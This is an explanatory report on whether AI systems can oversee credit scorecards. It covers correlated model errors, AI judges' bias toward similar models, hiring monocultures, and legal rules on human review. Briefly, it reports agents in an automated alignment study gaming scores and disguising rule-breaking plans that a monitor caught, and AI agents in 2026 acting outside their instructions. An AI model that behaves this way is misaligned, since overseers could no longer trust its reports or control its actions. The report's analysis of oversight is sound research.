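A model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to improve the model's scores on several tests of the same behaviour at once, without significantly harming its general abilities. For each of the ten problems, the highest-scoring method also raised the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

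For comparison, 28 experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

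Another experiment had a slightly weaker model repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on a general capability index, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. An overseer can therefore improve a somewhat more capable model if it has a good way to measure the problem. This is one early result with a very small capability gap, so it doesn't show that a much weaker model could do the same.

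A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in a few they disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported, though they note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

All this work relied on tests that people had already chosen for the problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that where work is hard to check, people and agents may miss the same systematic errors and become wrongly confident that they have succeeded. A bank could ask an AI to stop its model from reacting to an applicant's neighbourhood, because it can test for that, but it could not ask the AI to make the model fair without first deciding how to test for fairness.

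### Why a more capable overseer may be harder to certify

A scorecard is easier to test than the general AI that might oversee it. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) explain that the developers of a specialised system define its task in advance and collect examples with known answers. The developers can then count the system's errors and compare error rates across groups.

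A general AI might instead write a two-page assessment of an application. Every sentence could be true and the assessment could still omit a decisive fact. Two good assessments could also differ, so there is no single correct answer to compare them with. Bias is harder to measure too. The AI might describe one man as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" for the same behaviour, and somebody would have to read thousands of assessments carefully to find the pattern. The AI's explanations may not reflect what produced its conclusions, and a new version may behave differently from the one the bank tested.

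Relins and Birks argue that if a general AI performs any step in a process, assessors should treat the whole process as general AI when judging its safety. They do not discuss AI overseers, but by this rule, a bank that added a general AI to check a well-tested credit scorecard would have less assurance that the process was safe. Even if the overseer caught more mistakes than any loan officer, the bank might be unable to prove it.

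There is no agreed way to measure the quality of loan officers' written judgments either, so the lack of one can't by itself be a reason to prefer people. They differ from an AI overseer in scale, because an officer's odd habit affects only the files she handles, while the same habit in an AI overseer would affect every applicant.

Relins and Birks also doubt that people can check a general AI's analysis without repeating the work. This is a good point about omissions, because a reader cannot see from the text what is missing. It is less convincing for individual claims, since an officer can compare two dates with a hospital letter much faster than she could write the whole assessment.

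### Limiting the overseer to a yes-or-no check

The bank could avoid much of this difficulty by letting the overseer read anything but only allowing it to let a decision stand or hold it for an officer. The bank could then test the overseer on files with known answers. For each group, it would count how many wrong decisions and how many correct ones the overseer held, much as the review formula requires for a human reviewer.

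Researchers already test general AI in this way. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) has a language model approve or deny mortgage applications by choosing one of two letters, then compares its answers for applicants with and without names associated with black Americans. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) tests an AI judge on cases whose true-or-false answers are known. In one case, a user's credit model has rejected an applicant, and the user asks whether to just confirm the rejection and close the file.

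The sepsis system is a stronger example because hospitals used it on real patients. It used a general language model as an intermediate step, and Shashikumar and colleagues could still measure how many of its alarms were right. Relins and Birks therefore go too far if their rule means that nobody can measure the accuracy of any process containing general AI. But such a test covers only one check by one version of the model, on cases like those in the test.

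The test also has to include enough wrong decisions about each group. If only ten concern one group and the overseer catches eight, its true catch rate for that group is probably between 49 and 94 per cent. The bank would need many more wrong decisions to tell whether the overseer served every group equally well.

A yes-or-no answer can also hide unequal treatment earlier in the process. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) examined 24,000 simulated credit applications in which AI agents played roles such as credit analyst and borrower advocate. It looked for disadvantage in scoring and scrutiny as well as approvals. An overseer might hold the same share of decisions in two groups but demand far more documents from one, so the bank would have to count those requests too.

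If the overseer also writes a note for the officer, the yes-or-no test doesn't cover the note. The bank could withhold it, but the officer would then have to find the problem herself. As a compromise, the bank could let the overseer point to a document and a date without arguing for a conclusion, so that the note contains less persuasion and more that the officer can check.

The hardest part of testing an AI overseer is finding out which decisions in the test files were really wrong. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) trains an AI to recheck rejected appeals from online sellers. It treats a second reviewer's past decisions as the correct answers, so an AI that repeated that reviewer's mistakes could still get a perfect score. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem in content moderation, where the people who measure quality often use the same rulebook as the system,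 so errors in the rulebook can make their figures wrong without anyone noticing.

Appeals can help because the person affected decides whether to complain. Many people never appeal, so appeals are a poor guide to the total number of errors, but they can set a minimum. If a bank rejects 10,000 applicants and reverses 300 rejections on appeal, at least 3 per cent of the rejections were wrong by its own standards. An overseer that had cleared all 10,000 rejections would have been wrong at least that often, whatever its test results had suggested.

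## Would an AI overseer be independent and fair?

An AI overseer that is right 95 per cent of the time may still catch few of a scorecard's mistakes if both are wrong about the same applicants.

Suppose the scorecard and the overseer are each wrong about 5 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent. But they may have correlated errors, which are mistakes that two systems make on the same cases more often than chance would give. For two systems with the same error rate *p* and an error correlation of *r* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones):

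*share of cases both get wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)*

With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 2.6 per cent of cases, ten times as often. Over 10,000 decisions, the difference looks like this:

| Error correlation | Scorecard's errors | Missed by the overseer | Caught by the overseer | Correct decisions wrongly disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 25 | 475 | 475 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 120 | 380 | 380 |
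| 0.5 | 500 | 262 | 238 | 238 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 405 | 95 | 95 |

The overseer is right 95 per cent of the time in every row, and it disputes fewer decisions as the correlation rises. A bank that chose the overseer that left officers the fewest disagreements to settle would therefore choose the worst one in the table.

Some of the errors an AI overseer shares with the system it checks are unavoidable. A few cases are hard for any reviewer, and no reviewer can account for a hospital stay that isn't in the file. The avoidable shared errors arise when the two systems learn from similar data by similar methods.

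### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

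Models sometimes make the same mistakes because some wrong answers are tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

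Two accurate systems will agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised one called CAPA:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Two systems that are each right on 95 per cent of yes-or-no decisions would agree on 90.5 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 95.25 per cent, as the scorecard and overseer do in the third row of the table, their similarity is 0.5. On questions with several options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave each option.

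Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. Goel and colleagues worry that people will hand more checking to AI just as its mistakes converge. However, they had to use multiple-choice tests and did not establish why the mistakes converge.

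Tests of newer models have also found highly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A panel of judges with correlated errors contains less evidence than its size suggests. A standard formula converts it into an equivalent number of independent votes:

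*effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli's figure for people is higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but it may be inflated because the test took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

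Lending depends on prediction, so a forecasting test is closer to the bank's problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is a possible exception. Claude's and Gemini's results across 62 tasks had a correlation of 0.12, although the weaker models in the same test averaged 0.90. But the paper scores how far answers deviate from a standard, not whether a decision is right, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

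If the bank uses several overseers, the correlation between each pair is not enough to work out how many wrong rejections all of them will miss. Suppose three overseers each miss 20 of the same 100 wrong rejections, and each pair has 10 misses in common. All three miss 10 wrong rejections if every pair shares the same 10, but none if each pair shares a different 10.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that real models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. All 67 models in one test failed the same 5.2 per cent of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that Chen predicted from those correlations. The finding rests on only 17 problems, and Chen works for a company, but whatever the true rate, a vote among overseers cannot produce the right answer if none of them has it.

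### AI judges that favour similar models

An AI overseer may also overrate systems that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 per cent against the small Qwen model's 41 per cent.

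The pattern went beyond models from the same family. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

An AI judge can favour another model simply because the two make the same mistakes. If both give the same wrong answer, the judge will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models. Underrating matters if a bank upgrades a system but keeps the old overseer, because the overseer will then dispute some decisions that the better system got right.

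A scorecard doesn't write anything, so an overseer can't favour its style or reasoning. The problem becomes more serious if the bank replaces the scorecard with a language model and picks another language model to oversee it.

### A general AI checking an older scoring system

A scorecard works so differently from a language model that one might expect them to make different mistakes. Researchers do not seem to have tested this with a current general AI and compared the result with the overlap in mistakes between two language models. The nearest evidence comes from medicine and is discouraging.

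Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, gave the same hospital data on 300 patients to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model. Each had to predict whether a patient would suffer sudden kidney damage. With four worked examples to guide it, the language model did as follows:

| | XGBoost right | XGBoost wrong |
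|---|---|---|
| Language model right | 196 | 9 |
| Language model wrong | 51 | 44 |

These counts give an error correlation of about 0.5, roughly what Chen and Hossain and colleagues found between leading language models. If doctors rechecked the 60 patients on whom the two disagreed, they could correct nine of XGBoost's 53 errors.

The language model fell furthest behind XGBoost when XGBoost was most confident. In those cases, XGBoost was right for 99 per cent of patients and the language model for only 65 per cent. When XGBoost was moderately confident, the two were about equally accurate. The language model's stated confidence did not help separate good objections from bad ones, because it stayed near 94 per cent whether the answer was right or wrong.

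This was a test of one small, weak model on one task, and the model had only the list of facts that XGBoost also had. The sepsis system did better with a language model because it could read the doctors' notes. If the bank's overseer has only the same information as the scorecard, it may not be independent even if its design is different.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared how language models and two classifier-like systems, which choose from a fixed list of answers and write no text, marked work such as essays and chemistry answers. When one of the classifiers, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Sending a classifier's uncertain cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7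 percentage points. The other classifier is built on a language model, so these results may not carry over to an old-fashioned scorecard.

### Who bears the shared errors

An overseer can reduce errors for every group and still leave one group relatively worse off. For example, a scorecard might be wrong about 4 per cent of applicants in group A and 10 per cent in group B. If the scorecard and the overseer both learned mostly from group A's records, the overseer might catch 80 per cent of the errors about group A but only 40 per cent of those about group B. Assuming the overseer introduces no new errors, the error rates fall to 0.8 and 6 per cent. A member of group B is then 7.5 times as likely as a member of group A to suffer an error, up from 2.5 times.

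A general AI is not necessarily fairer than the specialised AI it oversees. Dasula and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Brown and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted patients' outcomes less accurately and less fairly than decision-tree models. A hospital that used either GPT model to check the decision-tree models for bias would have put the less fair system in charge. Both GPT models are now old, so the result may not hold for today's AI, but it is a reason to test an overseer's fairness.

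The largest audit of real decisions covers software that doesn't use language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one screening company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other players, then used it to decide which applicants to recommend.

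US regulators may investigate a hiring method if it selects a group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, 10.6 per cent of the jobs failed for Black applicants and 5.3 per cent failed for Asian applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to jobs that failed.

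The company had tried to remove bias from each model it built, and outside researchers whose study it funded had confirmed that seven models were trained under limits meant to do this. The correction seems to have worked on average but not for every job. An AI overseer that checked only the overall results would have missed this, so a bank should have its overseer check each loan product separately.

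Only about 40 per cent of applicants in the audit stated their race, and nobody measured whether the games predicted performance at work, so the gaps don't show how many rejections were mistaken.

Comparing the software with people is difficult. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. That is lower than 10.6 per cent, but the experiment tested the effect of a name, while the 10.6 per cent figure comes from a study that compared selection rates. Some of the 108 companies probably used software too. Other experiments have also found bias in human reviewers, so neither people nor software can be assumed to be fair.

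### One overseer for every bank

Human reviewers disagree with each other, which is unfair to people with identical records but gives a rejected applicant a second chance elsewhere. Suppose the woman who missed payments while in hospital applies to ten banks, and every scorecard rejects her because none has a field for illness. If each bank has an officer with a 50% chance of spotting the problem, independent of the others, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten banks use the same AI overseer, and it spots half of such problems, there is a 50% chance that it misses hers and all ten banks reject her.

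Real officers are less independent than this, since they share training and habits. The shared overseer also has an advantage, because once somebody finds the fault, its developer can correct it for every bank at once. Until the developer corrects it, every bank will reject the people the fault affects.

Something like this already happens in hiring. Of the pymetrics applicants who applied for four jobs, 10 per cent were recommended for none of them. The software turned down 41.8 per cent of applications on average, so if its decisions had been independent, only about 3 per cent of these applicants would have been rejected for all four. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent got no recommendation. Even when pymetrics used different models for different jobs, it gave them the same game results, which it kept for 330 days.

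Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with Kline's 108 companies, which did not share a screening company. Applicants there were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as chance would predict. The contrast probably overstates the effect of sharing software, because Kline's team designed its invented applicants to be equally appealing. Some real applicants are weaker than others and would get more rejections from any set of employers, whether people or software screened them.

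A further test suggests that few people were unemployable. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and 52 models recommended even the least successful applicant. But if applicants stuck to jobs like those they had already applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

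Using different language models gives only partial protection. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When all the employers used the same model, three-quarters of applicants got no interviews. When 20 employers each used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. If the models' rankings had been unrelated, fewer than 1 per cent would have got none. Some of the 20 per cent may have been poor candidates whom any careful employer would reject.

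*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared system excludes more people overall. If every employer ranks applicants in the same order, the top candidate can take only one job, so the next employer moves down the list. The same number of people end up without work as when employers use different systems, though probably different people. In Kim and colleagues' second simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, those who were hired got jobs they liked better when all employers used one model, because the favoured applicants could choose between offers.

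This reply works well for jobs, since an employer with a vacancy has to fill it. It works less well for loans, because a bank has no vacancy pushing it to reconsider the woman it rejected when a better-rated applicant borrows elsewhere. Even in hiring, it matters who is left out, and the paper accepts that a shared system would be especially worrying if it kept excluding people of one race or sex.

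### Making an overseer more independent

Choosing an overseer from a different provider appears to reduce shared errors only slightly. Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different ones. Hossain and colleagues found no real difference among the leading models they tested, with correlations of 0.40 within one provider and 0.42 across providers.

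Choosing a model of a different capability changed much more. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But small models make many more errors, which limits how useful they are as overseers. Applying Hossain and colleagues' approximate figures to 1,000 decisions by a system that gets 80 wrong gives:

| Overseer | Accuracy | Error correlation with the system | Errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly disputed |
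|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 92% | 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| A small open model | 66% | 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The weaker overseer catches more errors but raises almost ten times as many false alarms. Combining the two kinds of overseer had mixed results. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, this raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, still below the 93.3 per cent that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved as a trio. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel performed best.

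Changing how a panel's votes are counted does little to correct errors that its members share. Kohli tested established methods that give more weight to better judges, and they recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to these errors, even when they could use the correct answers.

Giving the overseer different information is more promising, as the sepsis notes suggest, provided that it doesn't also adopt the scorecard's assessment. Dasula and colleagues showed their language model which facts had most influenced XGBoost. The language model's accuracy rose from 68 to 75 per cent, but the factor it ranked as most important matched XGBoost's for 82 per cent of patients, up from 1 per cent. A bank could have its overseer make an assessment before it sees the score, just as an officer can decide first to avoid automation bias.

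Different training data should help for the same reason, though the evidence is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that when a weaker model trained a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two had initially made different mistakes. They did not test whether giving an overseer different data reduces the errors it shares with the system it checks.

A bank can use planted test cases to check an AI overseer, just as it can to check its officers. They show how many of the scorecard's errors the overseer misses, though they don't make it more independent. The best test cases are real mistakes that the scorecard has made. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for finding shared mistakes and choosing a voting method. When they used 100 such examples to choose a method for each of eight other datasets, they chose a simple majority vote every time, so the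 examples were a safeguard there rather than an improvement. Planted cases can contain only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already noticed.

An overseer must also report what it finds. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their instructions in several incidents, so a bank should not assume that an AI overseer will be honest.

People have to look for the remaining errors by reading files on which the scorecard and the overseer agree. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on work marked by grades, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with human markers, so a person may object where a second AI would not. With the error correlation of 0.5 from the first table, the two systems disagree on 475 of 10,000 files, and the scorecard is wrong in half of those. They agree on the other 9,525, but both are wrong on 262 of them. Officers who read a random 200 of the agreed files would find five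 or six wrong decisions.

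## When human review could end

A bank must have a person review a decision if the law requires it, even if the bank's AI overseer does better in every test. Where the law lets the bank choose, ending human review still requires evidence that the bank's officers no longer improve the decisions.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The GDPR's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, another law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must still let a rejected applicant give her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.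 EU law therefore lets such a bank decide applications without an officer reading each one, provided an officer is available to people who ask.

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign each rejection. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender might not know how the agency had reached the score.

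The same reasoning could apply to an AI overseer. If officers accept its findings 99 times in 100, a court might well treat the finding as the decision and the officer's signature as a formality. The *SCHUFA* case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so the point isn't settled for a bank that runs its own overseer. But in their guidance, European regulators already expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

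In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a bank, for example, could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The changes to the EU's AI Act that became law in July 2026 were in a different bill, so Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the European Parliament and the member states also adopt the proposal.

The AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or filter job applications. Developers must build them so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the bank or employer using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to check every case. But when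 a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of Article 22, so organisations can now make most significant decisions by machine alone without meeting one of the three exceptions. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, including health information. Such rules could affect the woman who missed payments while in hospital, in either the UK or the EU. An organisation would need a stronger legal basis, such as her explicit consent, to let an AI use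 her hospital letter to decide her case alone.

California, by contrast, is restricting automated dismissals. On 30 September 2026 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 2027, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that if they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, so a signature alone is not enough. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. However, the Act doesn't define "primarily", so employers could argue that they relied on the system too little to need this review.

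The Act does not protect job seekers. An earlier bill would have also covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he thought its rules were too broad.

### Whether an AI could do the legally required review

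None of these laws would accept an AI in place of the person:

| Law | What a person must do | What an AI overseer could do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in the decision or, under the contract and consent exceptions, review it on request | Check decisions that fall under an exception and that nobody contests |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversee the system, with the power to override and stop it | Alert the people who oversee it |
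| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Review a decision on request | Check decisions that nobody contests |
| California's SB 947 | Corroborate a dismissal that rests primarily on a system | Gather evidence for the reviewer |

A decision is still automated if a second AI oversees it. SB 947 covers any AI that issues a "score, classification, or recommendation" to assist or replace human judgment, so an AI overseer would also be a system that an employer can't rely on alone. Some other governments are just as explicit. Talia Gillis's article for ECGI, the European Corporate Governance Institute, quotes Canada's rule for high-impact federal decisions, under which "the final decision must be made by a human", and Washington State's facial recognition law, which requires a reviewer with the authority to alter the decision.

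A law can also rest on reasons other than accuracy. When SB 947 passed the legislature, Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said in a statement from his office that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". Even an AI overseer that never made a mistake would not meet that concern, though a good record might make legislators less worried about it.

AI may end up doing the review anyway. In the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how companies should meet the requirement for a competent overseer. She cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded model answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A loan officer with too many files could do the same, and the bank's records would still show a human review.

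US banks have more freedom than European ones to end human review. No federal law entitles a rejected credit card applicant to have a person reconsider the application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination and requires lenders to give their main reasons for a rejection. A US bank could therefore legally end most of its human review now, but whether it should depends on the evidence.

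### How many cases the bank would have to check

Suppose officers thoroughly investigate a random sample of the decisions an AI overseer has cleared, and find none that are wrong. The overseer may still miss some errors that happened not to be in the sample. If it wrongly clears a share *p* of decisions, the chance of finding nothing wrong in *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate high enough to make this chance less than 5 per cent, which gives a simple rule:

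*95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the officers therefore need about 3,000 cases without a failure. If they find any failures, they need more:

| Failures found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Applicants needed if the group is 2% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 237,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 315,000 |
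| 5 | 10,500 | 526,000 |

The last column shows what a fairness test would take for one small group. The officers would have to investigate only the group's 3,000 files out of 150,000. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours. But a bank with 50,000 applicants a year would have to wait three years for enough members of the group to apply.

Testing how the overseer treats a group also requires knowing who belongs to it. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race except for mortgages, so they have to estimate it from details such as surnames and addresses. These estimates would count some people outside the group as members, which could make the overseer's treatment of the group look better or worse than it is.

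A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. An overseer that fails once in 2,000 cases is twice as good as the bank requires, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. The bank would do better to plan a larger test that allows a few failures, as long as it sets the number allowed in advance. If it kept testing until the results looked good enough, an inadequate overseer could eventually pass by luck.

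Nobody has settled what rate the bank should have to show. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act for mentioning unfair bias without setting a measure of fairness. The paper proposes that companies publish standard measures every year on a public platform, which would also show whether they had been independently audited. This would help outsiders compare systems, but somebody would still have to choose the measure and the limit.

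Officers improve on the overseer only if more than half of their overrides are right, so a low failure rate isn't quite the right test either. Suppose officers review 10,000 cleared decisions and overturn 60, and an independent investigation finds that 25 of the overrides were right and 35 were wrong. Their review has added ten errors overall. But with only 60 overrides, the true share that are right could be from about 30 to 55 per cent, so the bank couldn't yet be sure that review does more harm than good.

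### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this assumes that an investigation can tell which decisions were wrong. Since a bank never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, an overseer that wrongly confirmed hundreds of rejections could have no recorded errors.

The bank could find out more by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it lent to 500 of them and 350 repaid, it would know that about 70 per cent of such applicants repay. At a loss of $2,000 per default, the experiment would cost $300,000, and 150 people would have a default on their records. A cheaper method is to follow rejected applicants who borrow elsewhere, though they are probably better risks than the rest.

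Even an observed outcome doesn't show whether an individual decision was right. If 100 applicants each have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, about ten will default, and the bank may still have been right to approve all of them. The bank can judge the decisions only as a group, which again requires enough cases.

Some banks would instead ask a panel of experienced officers to decide the test cases. The panel could uncover facts such as a hospital stay, but a test that uses the panel's decisions as the standard could show only that an AI agrees with good officers, not that it is better than they are.

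### When the proof runs out

Three thousand clean cases are evidence about one version of a system and the kind of people who applied at the time. That evidence may no longer be valid after an update to the overseer or a recession that changes who applies.

This can make the proof impossible for small groups. The bank with 50,000 applicants a year sees only 1,000 from a group that makes up 2 per cent. If it replaces its overseer every year, it can show at best that the group's failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. It could keep each version longer, or pool its results with other banks that use the same system. It could also accept weaker evidence for small groups, but the people in them would then have less protection than everyone else.

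The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices. A developer can describe which changes it plans to make and how it will test them, and the FDA can approve the plan along with the device. A bank could similarly decide in advance which changes to its overseer require a short check and which bring back full human review.

### Where people have already stepped back

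Medicine and transport have gone further than lending in testing whether people can stop checking a machine's work. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the back of the eye and can cause blindness. It was the first AI diagnostic system the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

The developer had tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a separate centre determined who had the disease, using more detailed images than the software received. IDx-DR detected about 87 per cent of the patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 90 per cent of the others, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent that the developer had set before the trial. It still missed about one sick patient in eight, but the FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes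 did not see an eye doctor every year, so for many of them the alternative was no test.

People still take the photographs, and an eye specialist examines anyone the system flags. Nobody reads the images of the patients it clears. The trial was also too small to measure accuracy well in particular groups. About 200 patients had the disease, so a group making up a tenth of them would have had about 20 cases. If the system caught 17 of those 20, its true detection rate for the group could be anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent.

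Driverless cars entered public service without full proof of their safety, which would have taken too long to gather. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This is the same rule of 3 ÷ *n*, applied to miles. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, long before its cars had driven that far. It relied on simulations and on miles driven with a person ready to take over. Better evidence came later, when a study by Waymo staff and colleagues covering 56.7 million driverless miles found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

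Waymo's cars still defer to people when they are unsure what to do. A car can ask remote staff a question, and it continues to do the driving while they answer. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and so many cars asked for help at once that some waited in the road for an answer. A bank with only enough officers for a normal day's deferrals could have the same problem in a recession, when its systems might be unsure about thousands of applicants in the same week.

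Regulators can require human supervision again after allowing a system to run without it. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting how safe its cars were.

Breast screening has kept more human review than either of these. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each scan. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one in which an AI scored each scan first. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest scores, which cut readings by 44 per cent. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

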